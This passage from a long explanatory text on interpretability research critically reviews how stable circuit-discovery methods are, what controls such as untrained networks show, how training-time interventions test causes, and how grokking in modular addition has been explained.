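Méloux and colleagues tested whether they would find the same circuit after resampling their data. They drew prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, until they had a set of the same size, then searched for a circuit again. Across three models and three tasks, including indirect objects, the average overlap between circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have about this overlap if they shared 72 connections, because 72 of the 128 distinct connections would be in both. With newly generated prompts or paraphrases, the average was about 0.8. The figure for resampling may be lower partly because a resampled set repeats some prompts and omits others, so it contains less information than a fresh one.

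The researchers' settings mattered too. In the billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, different variants of the method sometimes found circuits for the same task that had almost nothing in common. But many of these circuits were poor anyway. Those for indirect objects had between 3 and 12 connections and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. Their instability is a reason to distrust the method at those settings. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues found with actual patching experiments and then tested.

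Better methods would remove only part of the variation. Méloux and colleagues also measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half of the average effect. The fast approximation increased the relative variation, but some variation was already present in the model.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method called CEAP, whose circuits were about as faithful as those of EAP-IG and at least as stable when the researchers resampled the data. Some of the instability therefore came from the older method. The paper attributes instability under rewording to the model instead. Prompts built from different templates tend to activate different circuits, so no single circuit could cover a task that people can phrase in countless ways. The paper also describes the extreme scores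 on individual prompts as largely harmless, because they often come from how researchers define the score.

If the model uses different circuits for different wordings, a second team that rewords the prompts and finds another circuit has shown that the first team's claim covers fewer prompts than they thought, but has not refuted it. The paraphrases that Méloux and colleagues used changed the circuits only moderately, so how serious this problem is probably depends on how far the wording departs from the original.

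Mixing many wordings does not solve the problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with Llama 3.1 in which a circuit found on an equal mixture of two tasks was faithful to both, while a circuit found on either task alone was not faithful to both. A single circuit that works for all the prompts may therefore combine two mechanisms.

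### Circuits for other tasks

A random set of components is a fairly easy control to beat, since most components may contribute little to anything. Li and Subramani (2026) used a harder control in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They studied five models on six tasks, including indirect objects, addition and science questions. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLPs with the largest estimated effects. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected on at least half of the task's prompts.

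These circuits passed the usual checks. With EAP-IG, the components in a task's circuit typically made up 88.6% of those selected for any one prompt. On most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLPs. But removing the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy.

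The circuits overlapped heavily. In one Llama model, all six shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. These components may be background conditions, like the normalisation layer in the last section. Li and Subramani also found that EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while its circuits and another method's for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. The choice of method could therefore affect which components end up in a circuit more than the choice of task does.

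They got the reverse result when they built circuits from individual neurons in the MLPs. Removing a task's own circuit now reduced accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's, although removing the circuit for the indirect-object task had no effect on accuracy. But different prompts for the same task relied on mostly different neurons, and the shared circuit typically covered only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a prompt.

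These results count against the automatic methods, and against the practice of calling a circuit the mechanism for a task because the model fails without it. They do not directly refute the GPT-2 small circuit, which contains no MLPs and which Wang and colleagues found by comparing prompts that differ mainly in their names. But none of the three original tests checked whether its heads were specific to indirect objects. Li and Subramani cite a study of GPT-2 medium in which 78% of the heads in the indirect-object circuit also helped the model identify the colours of objects. The researchers took this as evidence that both tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani object that heads needed for every task would produce the same overlap.

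### Untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran, so some were bound to give positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, and that researchers should run their methods on networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing.

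The paper gives a simple demonstration with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 film reviews. Some patterns in the network's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, though the paper notes that correcting for multiple tests would be expected to remove these correlations. A small classifier trained on the activations also predicted whether a review was positive better than chance. An untrained network still passes on information about the words in its input, so a classifier can learn to use that information even though the network does not.

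Heap and colleagues reported a related result in 2025 about sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break activations down into features. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they found features that seemed interpretable in transformers with random weights. The fact that a feature makes sense to a person is therefore not evidence that the model learned it. The result does not show that the features of trained models are meaningless, since some may reflect patterns that are in the text before any learning.

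Circuit researchers have some protection against this kind of error because they start with something the model can do. An untrained GPT-2 small would not reliably prefer the right name, so there would be no capability to explain. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive studies of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations, including for networks with random weights. Researchers disagree about what to conclude when several explanations fit one model equally well.

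A partly trained checkpoint is often a more informative control than random weights, because it has learned a good deal about language but may not yet be able to do the task. Li and Subramani ran their analysis on checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Its circuits were most consistent from prompt to prompt within the first 32 billion tokens of training and less consistent afterwards, although its accuracy was near chance for most of training. A method can therefore keep selecting the same components in a model that cannot yet do the task. If the researcher with the two checkpoints runs the same search at step 4,000 and gets the same three heads, then finding them at step 6,000 does little to explain why accuracy rose in between.

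## What would show that a change during training caused the capability?

If the same search finds no circuit at step 4,000, the researcher can search the checkpoints in between to see when each head forms. Suppose the labelling head starts to label at about step 4,500 and accuracy begins to climb soon afterwards. The complete circuit cannot have caused the capability, because the capability consists of that circuit working. But the formation of one head could have caused the later changes that completed the circuit.

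### Why appearing together is weak evidence

Other histories would produce the same graph. At about step 4,400 the model might have learned to tell names apart more clearly, which helped the labelling head to form and separately improved the answers. The two changes would then have a common cause, and neither would have led to the other. The order could also be the reverse of what it seems. In the two-number example, labels help only if the copying head reads them, so a weak copying head that nobody measured could have come first.

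Checkpoints may be too far apart to show whether the change came before the capability. If developers saved the model every 2,000 steps, everything that happened between two saves seems simultaneous. The saved files can also be wrong. Xun (2026) reports in *Lagged Coupling* that a public set of checkpoints for the language model Pythia-2.8B included files with different step numbers but identical weights. A graph based on those files would falsely show a pause in learning.

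### Comparing runs with and without the change

To find out what the labelling head contributed, the researcher can interfere with it during training and compare the results with runs left alone:

effect = average over seeds of (outcome with the intervention − outcome without it)

A computer can repeat a training run exactly, so a researcher can train a model from each seed both with and without the change. A drug trial cannot do the equivalent with its patients. One pair of runs is still not enough, because even an irrelevant change can alter the course of a run, and the size of the effect may depend on the seed.

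The outcome could be whether the model acquires the capability or when it does. Suppose the researcher suppresses the labelling head in 20 runs, with one of two invented results:

| Runs that can match residents with cities | By step 9,000 | By step 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Head suppressed: delay | 4 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Head suppressed: prevention | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

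Someone who stopped training at step 9,000 could not tell whether the intervention had delayed the capability or prevented it. Replacing such a table with the average time to acquisition is risky, because some runs never acquire the capability. If the researcher leaves those runs out, an intervention that makes the slowest runs fail will seem to speed up learning.

A change in training can also have an effect that doesn't show up in the average across runs. For example, an average accuracy of 50% could come from 20 models that each score about 50%, or from ten that score 100% and ten that score 0%. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, and ask how a change in the data changes that distribution. In one small experiment, removing one training example moved the average prediction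 only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run.

### What else an intervention changes

A training-time intervention is a deliberate change to the data, loss, weights or activations during training. Each kind also disturbs something the researcher did not mean to test:

| Intervention | Example | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or repeating data | Leave out sentences that say where people live | The model sees fewer names and cities, and more of everything else |
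| Masking part of the loss | Keep those sentences, but ignore how well the model predicts the city | Fewer tokens contribute to each update |
| Adding a penalty | Raise the loss whenever the labelling head attends from a city to a name | Other weights adjust to avoid the penalty, and the model may fit ordinary text less well |
| Fixing activations or weights | Hold the labelling head's output at its average until step 10,000 | Later layers receive unusual inputs, and the model has one head fewer to learn with |

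Masking has the advantage of keeping the text in the model's input. Researchers used it to train a model called Hapax, leaving out the loss on tokens that an induction head could predict.

Side effects can resemble the effect a researcher is testing for. If a penalty on the labelling head slows all learning by half, the model will be late to match residents with cities even if that head plays no part in the task. Useful controls include putting an equally strong penalty on an unrelated head and testing other capabilities. If the model is equally late in learning to complete proverbs, the delay is only weak evidence that the labelling head matters.

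In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on eight simple tasks and froze one layer's weights for the first 1,000 steps. Freezing the layer nearer the output delayed learning of three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the other layer brought it forward by 8,000. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed learning, and Billa concluded that the experiment gave no reliable causal evidence. The paper also gives two figures for when the unfrozen model learned the task, step 7,500 and step 19,500. That 12,000-step difference is nearly as large as the 14,000-step delay.

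### Grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra, ran a much fuller experiment on how BERT learns grammar. BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. In trained BERT models, some attention heads specialise in particular grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head might link "ugly" to "nests" and another "nests" to "builds". The team called this pattern syntactic attention structure.

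To measure it, they found the best head for each grammatical relation and checked which other word it linked most strongly to each word:

attachment score = words that the best head links to their grammatical parent ÷ all words tested

A word's parent is the word it depends on, so "nests" is the parent of "ugly". To measure the capability, they used BLiMP, a collection of 67 tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

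In each of three seeds, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attachment score shot up at the beginning of this fall and then levelled off. The BLiMP score took off later, while the loss was still dropping. The team located each transition at the step *t* where the curve *f* bent upwards most sharply, which is where this quantity is largest:

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

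Here Δ is a fixed number of steps. Both transitions remained when continuous measures replaced the two scores, so the choice of metric did not create them.

The attention structure appeared before the grammatical capability, which suggests that it led to the capability. But among 25 finished BERT models with different seeds, those with higher attachment scores were no better at grammar. The structure could still be a cause if a model needs only a certain amount of it and all 25 had enough.

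Chen and colleagues therefore changed the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages over three seeds, with the ordinary part of the loss only:

| Training | Loss at step 100,000 | BLiMP | Loss at step 300,000 | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
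| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Structure penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Structure penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Penalising the structure throughout training lowered the grammar score, and the models showed no sign of catching up by step 300,000. The gap may not really have widened, since the standard errors at that point were 5 percentage points for both the ordinary and the penalised models. The team concluded that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. But the penalised models still scored better than guessing, so they had learned some grammar without it.

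The penalty also raised the loss, so it may have made the models worse in general, but that does not seem to be enough to lower the grammar score. The models rewarded for the structure had an even higher loss, yet they did as well on BLiMP as the ordinary models.

A more specific side effect is harder to exclude. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and the penalised models paid less attention to nearby words, so their grammar might have suffered because they lost local information of any kind. This is a version of the fat-handedness problem. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be something closely associated with the structure they measured, but reply that their penalty was narrowly targeted and that when they made the structure appear at different times, the grammatical capability still came after it. A good further test would be to penalise attention between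 words that are equally close but not grammatically linked.

Surprisingly, when the team applied the penalty only briefly and lifted it at step 3,000, the structure appeared sooner and rose more sharply than in ordinary training. At step 100,000 the loss was slightly but significantly lower, though the small difference in grammar was not significant. The advantage had gone by step 300,000, so the brief penalty sped up learning without improving the final model.

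The team suspects that the structure competes with another strategy. In models under the penalty, the loss began to fall quickly at about step 6,000, earlier than usual. Predictions improved first where the model could see a long stretch of text, which suggests that it was using the meaning of distant words rather than local grammar. A short head start on this strategy might give the model better material for learning grammar afterwards. As the team made the penalty much longer, the structure appeared later and more weakly, until it no longer appeared in its usual form. Models did worst when the team lifted the penalty while the other strategy was taking hold.

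This account of the competing strategy is tentative, partly because the team had too few checkpoints to see whether ordinary BERT goes through the same sequence. But the experiment shows why the timing of an intervention matters. A researcher who tried only the 3,000-step penalty might have concluded that the structure holds models back, while testing the permanent penalty alone would not have shown that a delay can help.

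### Early signs of a capability

Training a large model many times is expensive, so a measurement that changed before a capability appeared would be useful even if it explained nothing. Biderman and colleagues note that someone could predict a property of a model by fitting a curve to past runs without understanding what causes that property. An early sign predicts a capability if researchers can use it to tell which runs will produce the capability, or when. For the sign to explain the capability, changing it must also change the outcome.

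Billa tested a measure called RankMe on transformers with between 405,000 and 151 million parameters. It estimates how many dimensions a model's activations occupy:

RankMe = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the share of the activations' total spread that lies along direction *i*. Activations spread evenly over ten directions have a RankMe of 10. On every task, the number collapsed within about the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. The hard tasks were addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. For these, the low point came before the model reached 50% accuracy in all 54 combinations of task, model size and seed.

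That record is less impressive than it sounds, because a collapse that happens at the start of training on every task will come before any capability that takes thousands of steps to learn. The collapse also did not predict which of the hard tasks a model would learn first. Billa says RankMe indicates whether a capability is coming, though not when, but one of the paper's own results counts against this. On a test of logical deduction, RankMe collapsed by step 32 in both Pythia-2.8B and the smaller Pythia-410M. The larger model eventually reached 50% accuracy, while the smaller one peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%.

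Xun looked for a more specific sign in six Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. At every model size, a probe could read the information needed for the answer almost perfectly by step 1,000, the first checkpoint tested. The largest model's own answers were barely better than guesses at first and became accurate only near the end of training. Because the probes succeeded this early in every model, their success could not indicate when a model would begin to answer well.

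A probe can also find information that the model does not use, as Kendiukhov (2025) warns in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*. To check for this, Xun pushed the activations in the direction that the probe read and compared the effect on the answer with that of equally large pushes in random directions. The probe's direction had no clear effect at 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It made the right answer less likely at four and more likely at one. About two of the 48 would cross the threshold for a clear effect by chance.

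According to the subtitle of *Lagged Coupling*, representations become readable before they become causal. There is good evidence that they become readable, but the experiment hardly shows them becoming causal. The models may use the same information along some other direction. Tests of Xun's two preregistered hypotheses, about how the timing would change with model size and training, were also inconclusive. In any case, the pushes did not alter any model's training, so they cannot show what led a model to acquire the capability.

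### Stages of development

Another approach divides training into stages by measuring how tightly the loss constrains the weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced the measure of that name. Take a set of weights at which the loss is at a local minimum, and consider all the nearby weights that raise the loss by no more than ε. As ε shrinks, the volume they fill shrinks too, roughly as

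volume ≈ constant × ε^λ

if we leave out a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. With a single weight *w* and a loss of *w*², the weight can range from −√ε to √ε, so the volume is 2ε^½ and λ is ½. If the loss is *w*⁴, the valley is flatter and λ is ¼. A second weight that has no effect on the loss leaves λ unchanged. A low coefficient therefore means that many changes to the weights do little harm.

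Researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near those of a checkpoint and measuring how much higher the loss is on average. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, did this throughout the training of a small language model, although the coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss. They divided training into five stages, with boundaries where the coefficient levelled off. The model learned which tokens commonly follow which in the first stage and longer common phrases in the second. The heads that make up the induction circuit formed in the third and fourth.

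The word "drives" in the title overstates the evidence. The stages coincide with changes in the model, which is all the abstract claims. The coefficient also isn't clearly an early sign of a capability. In Billa's smallest model, it peaked at about step 400 and then declined steadily, with no distinct event before each capability appeared.

There is a theory of why such stages might occur, but it concerns Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible weights by how well they fit the data. With *n* training examples, it favours the solution with the lowest value of

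*n* × loss + λ × log *n*

plus smaller terms. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.05 and a coefficient of 40. Up to about 5,100 examples the formula favours the first, and beyond that it favours the second. A gradual increase in data can therefore produce a sudden switch to a more complex solution. If gradient descent behaved in the same way, this would help explain why a model changes in stages. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call that correspondence a hypothesis, with some evidence in its favour.

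Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied the same small model's development in more detail in *Embryology of a Language Model*. For each token in a sample of text, they calculated 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one per attention head. Each describes how changes to that head's weights affect the prediction of that token compared with the loss overall. They then drew a map that placed tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. As the induction circuit formed, the tokens it helps to predict moved away from the rest. The map also showed a previously unnoticed group of spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks. The map's overall shape was similar across four seeds.

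The comparison to embryology suits this work because the maps describe what develops and in what order. They can help researchers choose what to intervene on, but they do not show what the intervention would do. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the training tokens most closely connected with the induction circuit, then changed how much weight those tokens had in training. The circuit formed sooner when the tokens had more weight, and formed later or not at all when they had less.

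In another experiment, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data: the brackets nest correctly, or there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string ")(" satisfies only the second. They calculated which strings would raise the local learning coefficient of one solution relative to the other and changed the training data accordingly. This altered the proportion of models that learned each rule.

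This is causal evidence about how the data affects which algorithm models learn. The strings that mattered most were nearly nested or had nearly equal numbers of brackets. The coefficient was a good guide to choosing these strings, but they might have favoured one rule for reasons that have little to do with the coefficient.

### What a training example contributed

Data attribution tries to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples. The simplest measure in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, is leave-one-out influence:

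influence of an example = test loss after training without it − test loss after training with it

Measuring the effect of removing each of *n* training examples takes *n* + 1 training runs, so researchers usually estimate it. The result also depends on whether "training without an example" means a fresh run or the same run with only that example missing. Biderman and colleagues treat these as two separate questions.

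Suppose one sentence about Ana's move to Oslo appeared at step 4,800 in the original run. The model would have acquired the capability 400 steps later if that sentence had been left out and the starting weights and the order of everything else had stayed the same. Over 20 new seeds, leaving the sentence out makes an average difference of only three steps. Both figures can be right, because 400 steps is the sentence's effect on this model and three steps is its average effect under the training recipe.

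Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show why most methods can answer only the second question. When a method predicts the result of retraining, its average squared error has two parts:

error = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the results between runs

Studying the data can't reduce the second part, because it comes from the seed. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. Their method then calculates how counting each example slightly more or less would have carried through every step of that run. They tested it by removing random sets of 1% of the training examples and retraining. For an image classifier, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. Averaging these predictions over many seeds would answer the question about the recipe too.

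Older methods based on influence functions use only the finished model. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that these methods cannot distinguish an example's effect during pre-training from its effect during later fine-tuning. This seriously limits their use in explaining how a capability arose.

Redundancy is a problem for both versions of the question. If thousands of sentences could have taught the model to match residents with cities, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, just as removing one of two copying heads did. The researcher would have to remove them as a group and then deal with the side effects of removing data.

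## How completely has the learning of modular addition been explained?

Nobody has fully explained how a large language model acquired a capability. Researchers have come closest with a much simpler case, small networks that learn modular addition. Modular addition works like a clock, where 10 o'clock plus 5 hours is 3 o'clock because the count starts again after 12. Several teams have studied how these networks add, why they learn to, and why they often learn so late in training.

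### Learning long after memorising

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In one run, on division modulo 97, the network trained on half of the table. It got almost all of that half right within 1,000 steps, but improved very little on the other half before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to do as well on it. The team called this delayed success grokking. Smaller training sets made the delay longer. On one table, when the training set was 25% to 30% of the entries, removing 1% of the table from the training set raised the typical learning time by 40% to 50%.

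Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network trained on 30% of them, about 3,800, and saw all of these at every step. It had memorised them by about step 1,400. Its accuracy on the other sums stayed low until about step 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%.

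### How the network adds

The network turns numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 5 becomes 150°. These add up to 450°, which points in the same direction as 90°, or 3 o'clock.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. For a modulus *P* and a whole number *k*, called the frequency, let

*w* = 2π*k* ÷ *P*

The embedding turns the first number, *a*, into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for the second number, *b*. The attention heads and the MLP then multiply these values in pairs and combine the products:

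cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For 10 and 5 on the clock, with *k* = 1, the first line gives 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0. The second gives (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90°.

Finally, the network needs a logit for every possible answer *c*. It uses a third identity:

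cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The values of cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed for each *c*, so the network can store them in its output weights. The result is greatest when *c* is the right answer. In the clock example, the right answer, 3, scores 1, while 4 scores 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

With 113 possible answers, one frequency is not enough. At *k* = 1, the number next to the right answer would score 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies and added up their scores. The table shows the scores for 100 + 20, which is 7 modulo 113, if all five frequencies count equally:

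| Possible answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

Frequency 14 hardly distinguishes 7 from 15, but frequency 35 separates them clearly.

The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. Sums of these five waves account for 95% of the variation in its logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Replacing the outputs of 433 of the MLP's 512 neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. This replacement is a harder test than the faithfulness tests on the indirect-object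 circuit, because those kept the model's own heads and did not check what the heads compute.

Four other seeds produced the same algorithm with different frequencies. Researchers now call this algorithm the Clock. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that networks can also learn alternatives, such as one called the Pizza.

### What happens before the jump

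A progress measure is a metric that improves smoothly before a sudden change and is causally linked to it. Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the algorithm to construct two:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls as the trigonometric circuit gets better at adding.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums when the experimenter removes those five frequencies and keeps the rest. It rises when the network comes to rely on the circuit for sums it had memorised.

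With these measures they divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Loss on training sums | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

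The circuit therefore forms thousands of steps before the jump, but until cleanup, what the network has memorised interferes with its answers to unseen sums. The gradual change shows up only in a metric based on the mechanism, because the ordinary loss on unseen sums, though continuous, also stays high and then drops suddenly.

During circuit formation, the network does better on unseen sums if an experimenter filters its logits to the five frequencies. This filtering alters the network's output using knowledge of the finished circuit, and no prompt does the same thing, so the improvement doesn't show that the network can already add and only needs elicitation. The network therefore gains the capability during cleanup, although most of the mechanism forms earlier.

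The progress measures have two limitations. The team found the key frequencies by examining the finished network, so they could not have used these exact measures to forecast its success. They suggest a version that checks all 56 frequencies, but using it would still require knowing the algorithm. They also had no way to predict when a network would suddenly generalise. The networks trained from five different seeds all finished memorising at about step 1,400 but generalised at different times.

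The measures give a series of constitutive explanations by showing how much of the mechanism is in place at each step, but they don't explain what makes the circuit grow either.

### Why the network generalises at all

Nanda and colleagues suspected that weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, causes the network to keep changing after it gets every training sum right. When they trained without it, the network never generalised and the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit did not form. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay.

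Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed this idea into a theory. With weight decay, training in effect minimises

total loss = ordinary loss + ½ × decay strength × sum of squared weights

Even when every training answer is right, larger logits make the model more confident and reduce the ordinary loss. But larger logits generally need larger weights, which increase the second term of the total loss. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit both get the training sums right, training can reduce the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

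Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the training set, because a memorising circuit has to store each new sum and a generalising circuit does not. Suppose, as a simplification, that memorising a sum adds 0.1 to the total of the squared weights, and that the trigonometric circuit has a total of 150 however many sums there are. The memorising circuit then has a smaller total for 1,000 sums (100) and a larger one for 3,000 (300). The two totals are equal at 1,500 sums, the critical dataset size.

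This explains why the network switches, but the switch is delayed only if the generalising circuit is also learned more slowly. Varma and colleagues showed this by simulating two ready-made circuits. They slowed one down by making its strength the product of two numbers that start small, as in the two-number example. The delay disappeared when both circuits were learned equally fast, and the generalising circuit never took over when it was less efficient than the other.

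They then tested several predictions on transformers that add modulo 113. To study pure memorisation, they trained networks on sums with random answers. As the number of sums grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, whereas networks that had generalised did not.

The theory's most striking prediction was ungrokking. If a network that has learned to add continues training on fewer sums than the critical number, it should go back to memorising, even though it already gets every remaining sum right. The team tested this with smaller and smaller sets of sums, and accuracy on unseen sums dropped sharply from near 100% to near zero at a certain set size. That size was almost the same whatever the strength of weight decay, as the theory also predicted. It is hard to see why anyone would have expected these results without the theory, so they are strong evidence for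 it.

Semi-grokking is weaker evidence. Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and get only some unseen sums right. The team found at least six clear cases in 200 runs, including one with 83% accuracy. But the theory would also have been consistent with every run settling on one circuit or the other.

One of Nanda and colleagues' results fits Varma and colleagues' theory less well. When trained on 30% of the sums modulo 53, only about 840 sums, Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised at the usual strength of weight decay but did at five times that strength. Under the theory, stronger decay should not change which circuit a network ends up using, though it can change how long the network takes to switch. The result is consistent with the theory if the runs with weaker decay were too short for the switch to happen.

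A larger gap is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay, as Power and colleagues' division network did. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suspect that gradient descent itself also tends to produce efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. They also don't explain why generalising circuits develop more slowly.

### Why it takes so long

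Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an explanation for the slowness. A network's features are the quantities it computes from its input on the way to an answer. In lazy training, the weights move so little that these features hardly change, and the output is roughly

output at the start + starting slopes × change in the weights

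In lazy training, a network can fit its training examples by recombining the random features it began with, but on many tasks it then performs badly on new examples. In rich training, the features change to suit the task. Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking happens when training starts lazy and becomes rich only after the network has fitted the training set.

Kumar and colleagues could make a network more or less lazy by multiplying its output by a constant. If the constant is large, tiny changes to the weights can fit the data. When they reduced the constant in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the delay in generalization shortened and eventually disappeared. They also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 without weight decay. It still grokked, while its weight norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, went up.

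The second experiment rules out shrinking weights as a general explanation of grokking, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. The experiment is weaker evidence against Varma and colleagues' theory, which concerns networks with weight decay and a different loss function. The first experiment fits their theory, since the delay should vanish if generalising features develop early. The two accounts may be compatible, with the generalising circuit developing slowly because of lazy training and winning because it is more efficient. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) supports such a combination. It describes a fast phase that ends in the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards the rich solution. Weight decay can trigger or accelerate this drift.

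Neither account covers every case of grokking. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed inputs. Linear regression has no features to learn and no competing circuits, so something else must cause the delay there. They suggest that grokking may be possible wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

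The role of the weight norm was still in dispute when *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) called its causal relationship to delayed generalisation unclear. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, then tested it directly. They first let networks learn addition modulo 59 normally and recorded the norm at which they generalised, which was always close to 55. In further runs, they rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a fixed multiple of that value:

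| Norm, as a multiple of its usual value at grokking | Median steps until the network generalised |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalised at every norm in the table, but each increase of 0.1 in the norm roughly doubled the time they took, at least up to about 1.25. At 1.30, none had generalised by step 20,000, but most had by step 30,000. An experimenter who stopped at step 20,000 would have wrongly concluded that this norm prevents generalisation. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect.

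Holding the norm high also makes each update smaller relative to the weights, but this seems unlikely to explain much of the delay. The relative size of an update is only about a third smaller at the highest norm in the table than at the lowest, and even an eightfold change in the step size changed the learning time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

This is good causal evidence that the norm affects when these networks generalise, and it explains why researchers could observe grokking at many different norms. It may be weak evidence about larger models. In a transformer with normalisation layers, holding the norm high made the delay at most about twice as long. Most large language models have such layers, but Nanda and colleagues' transformer had none.

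### Why it uses angles

A network that saw every sum could solve modular addition with a lookup table, so showing that waves also work does not explain why training produces them. Two papers from 2026 address this question for two-layer networks without attention heads.

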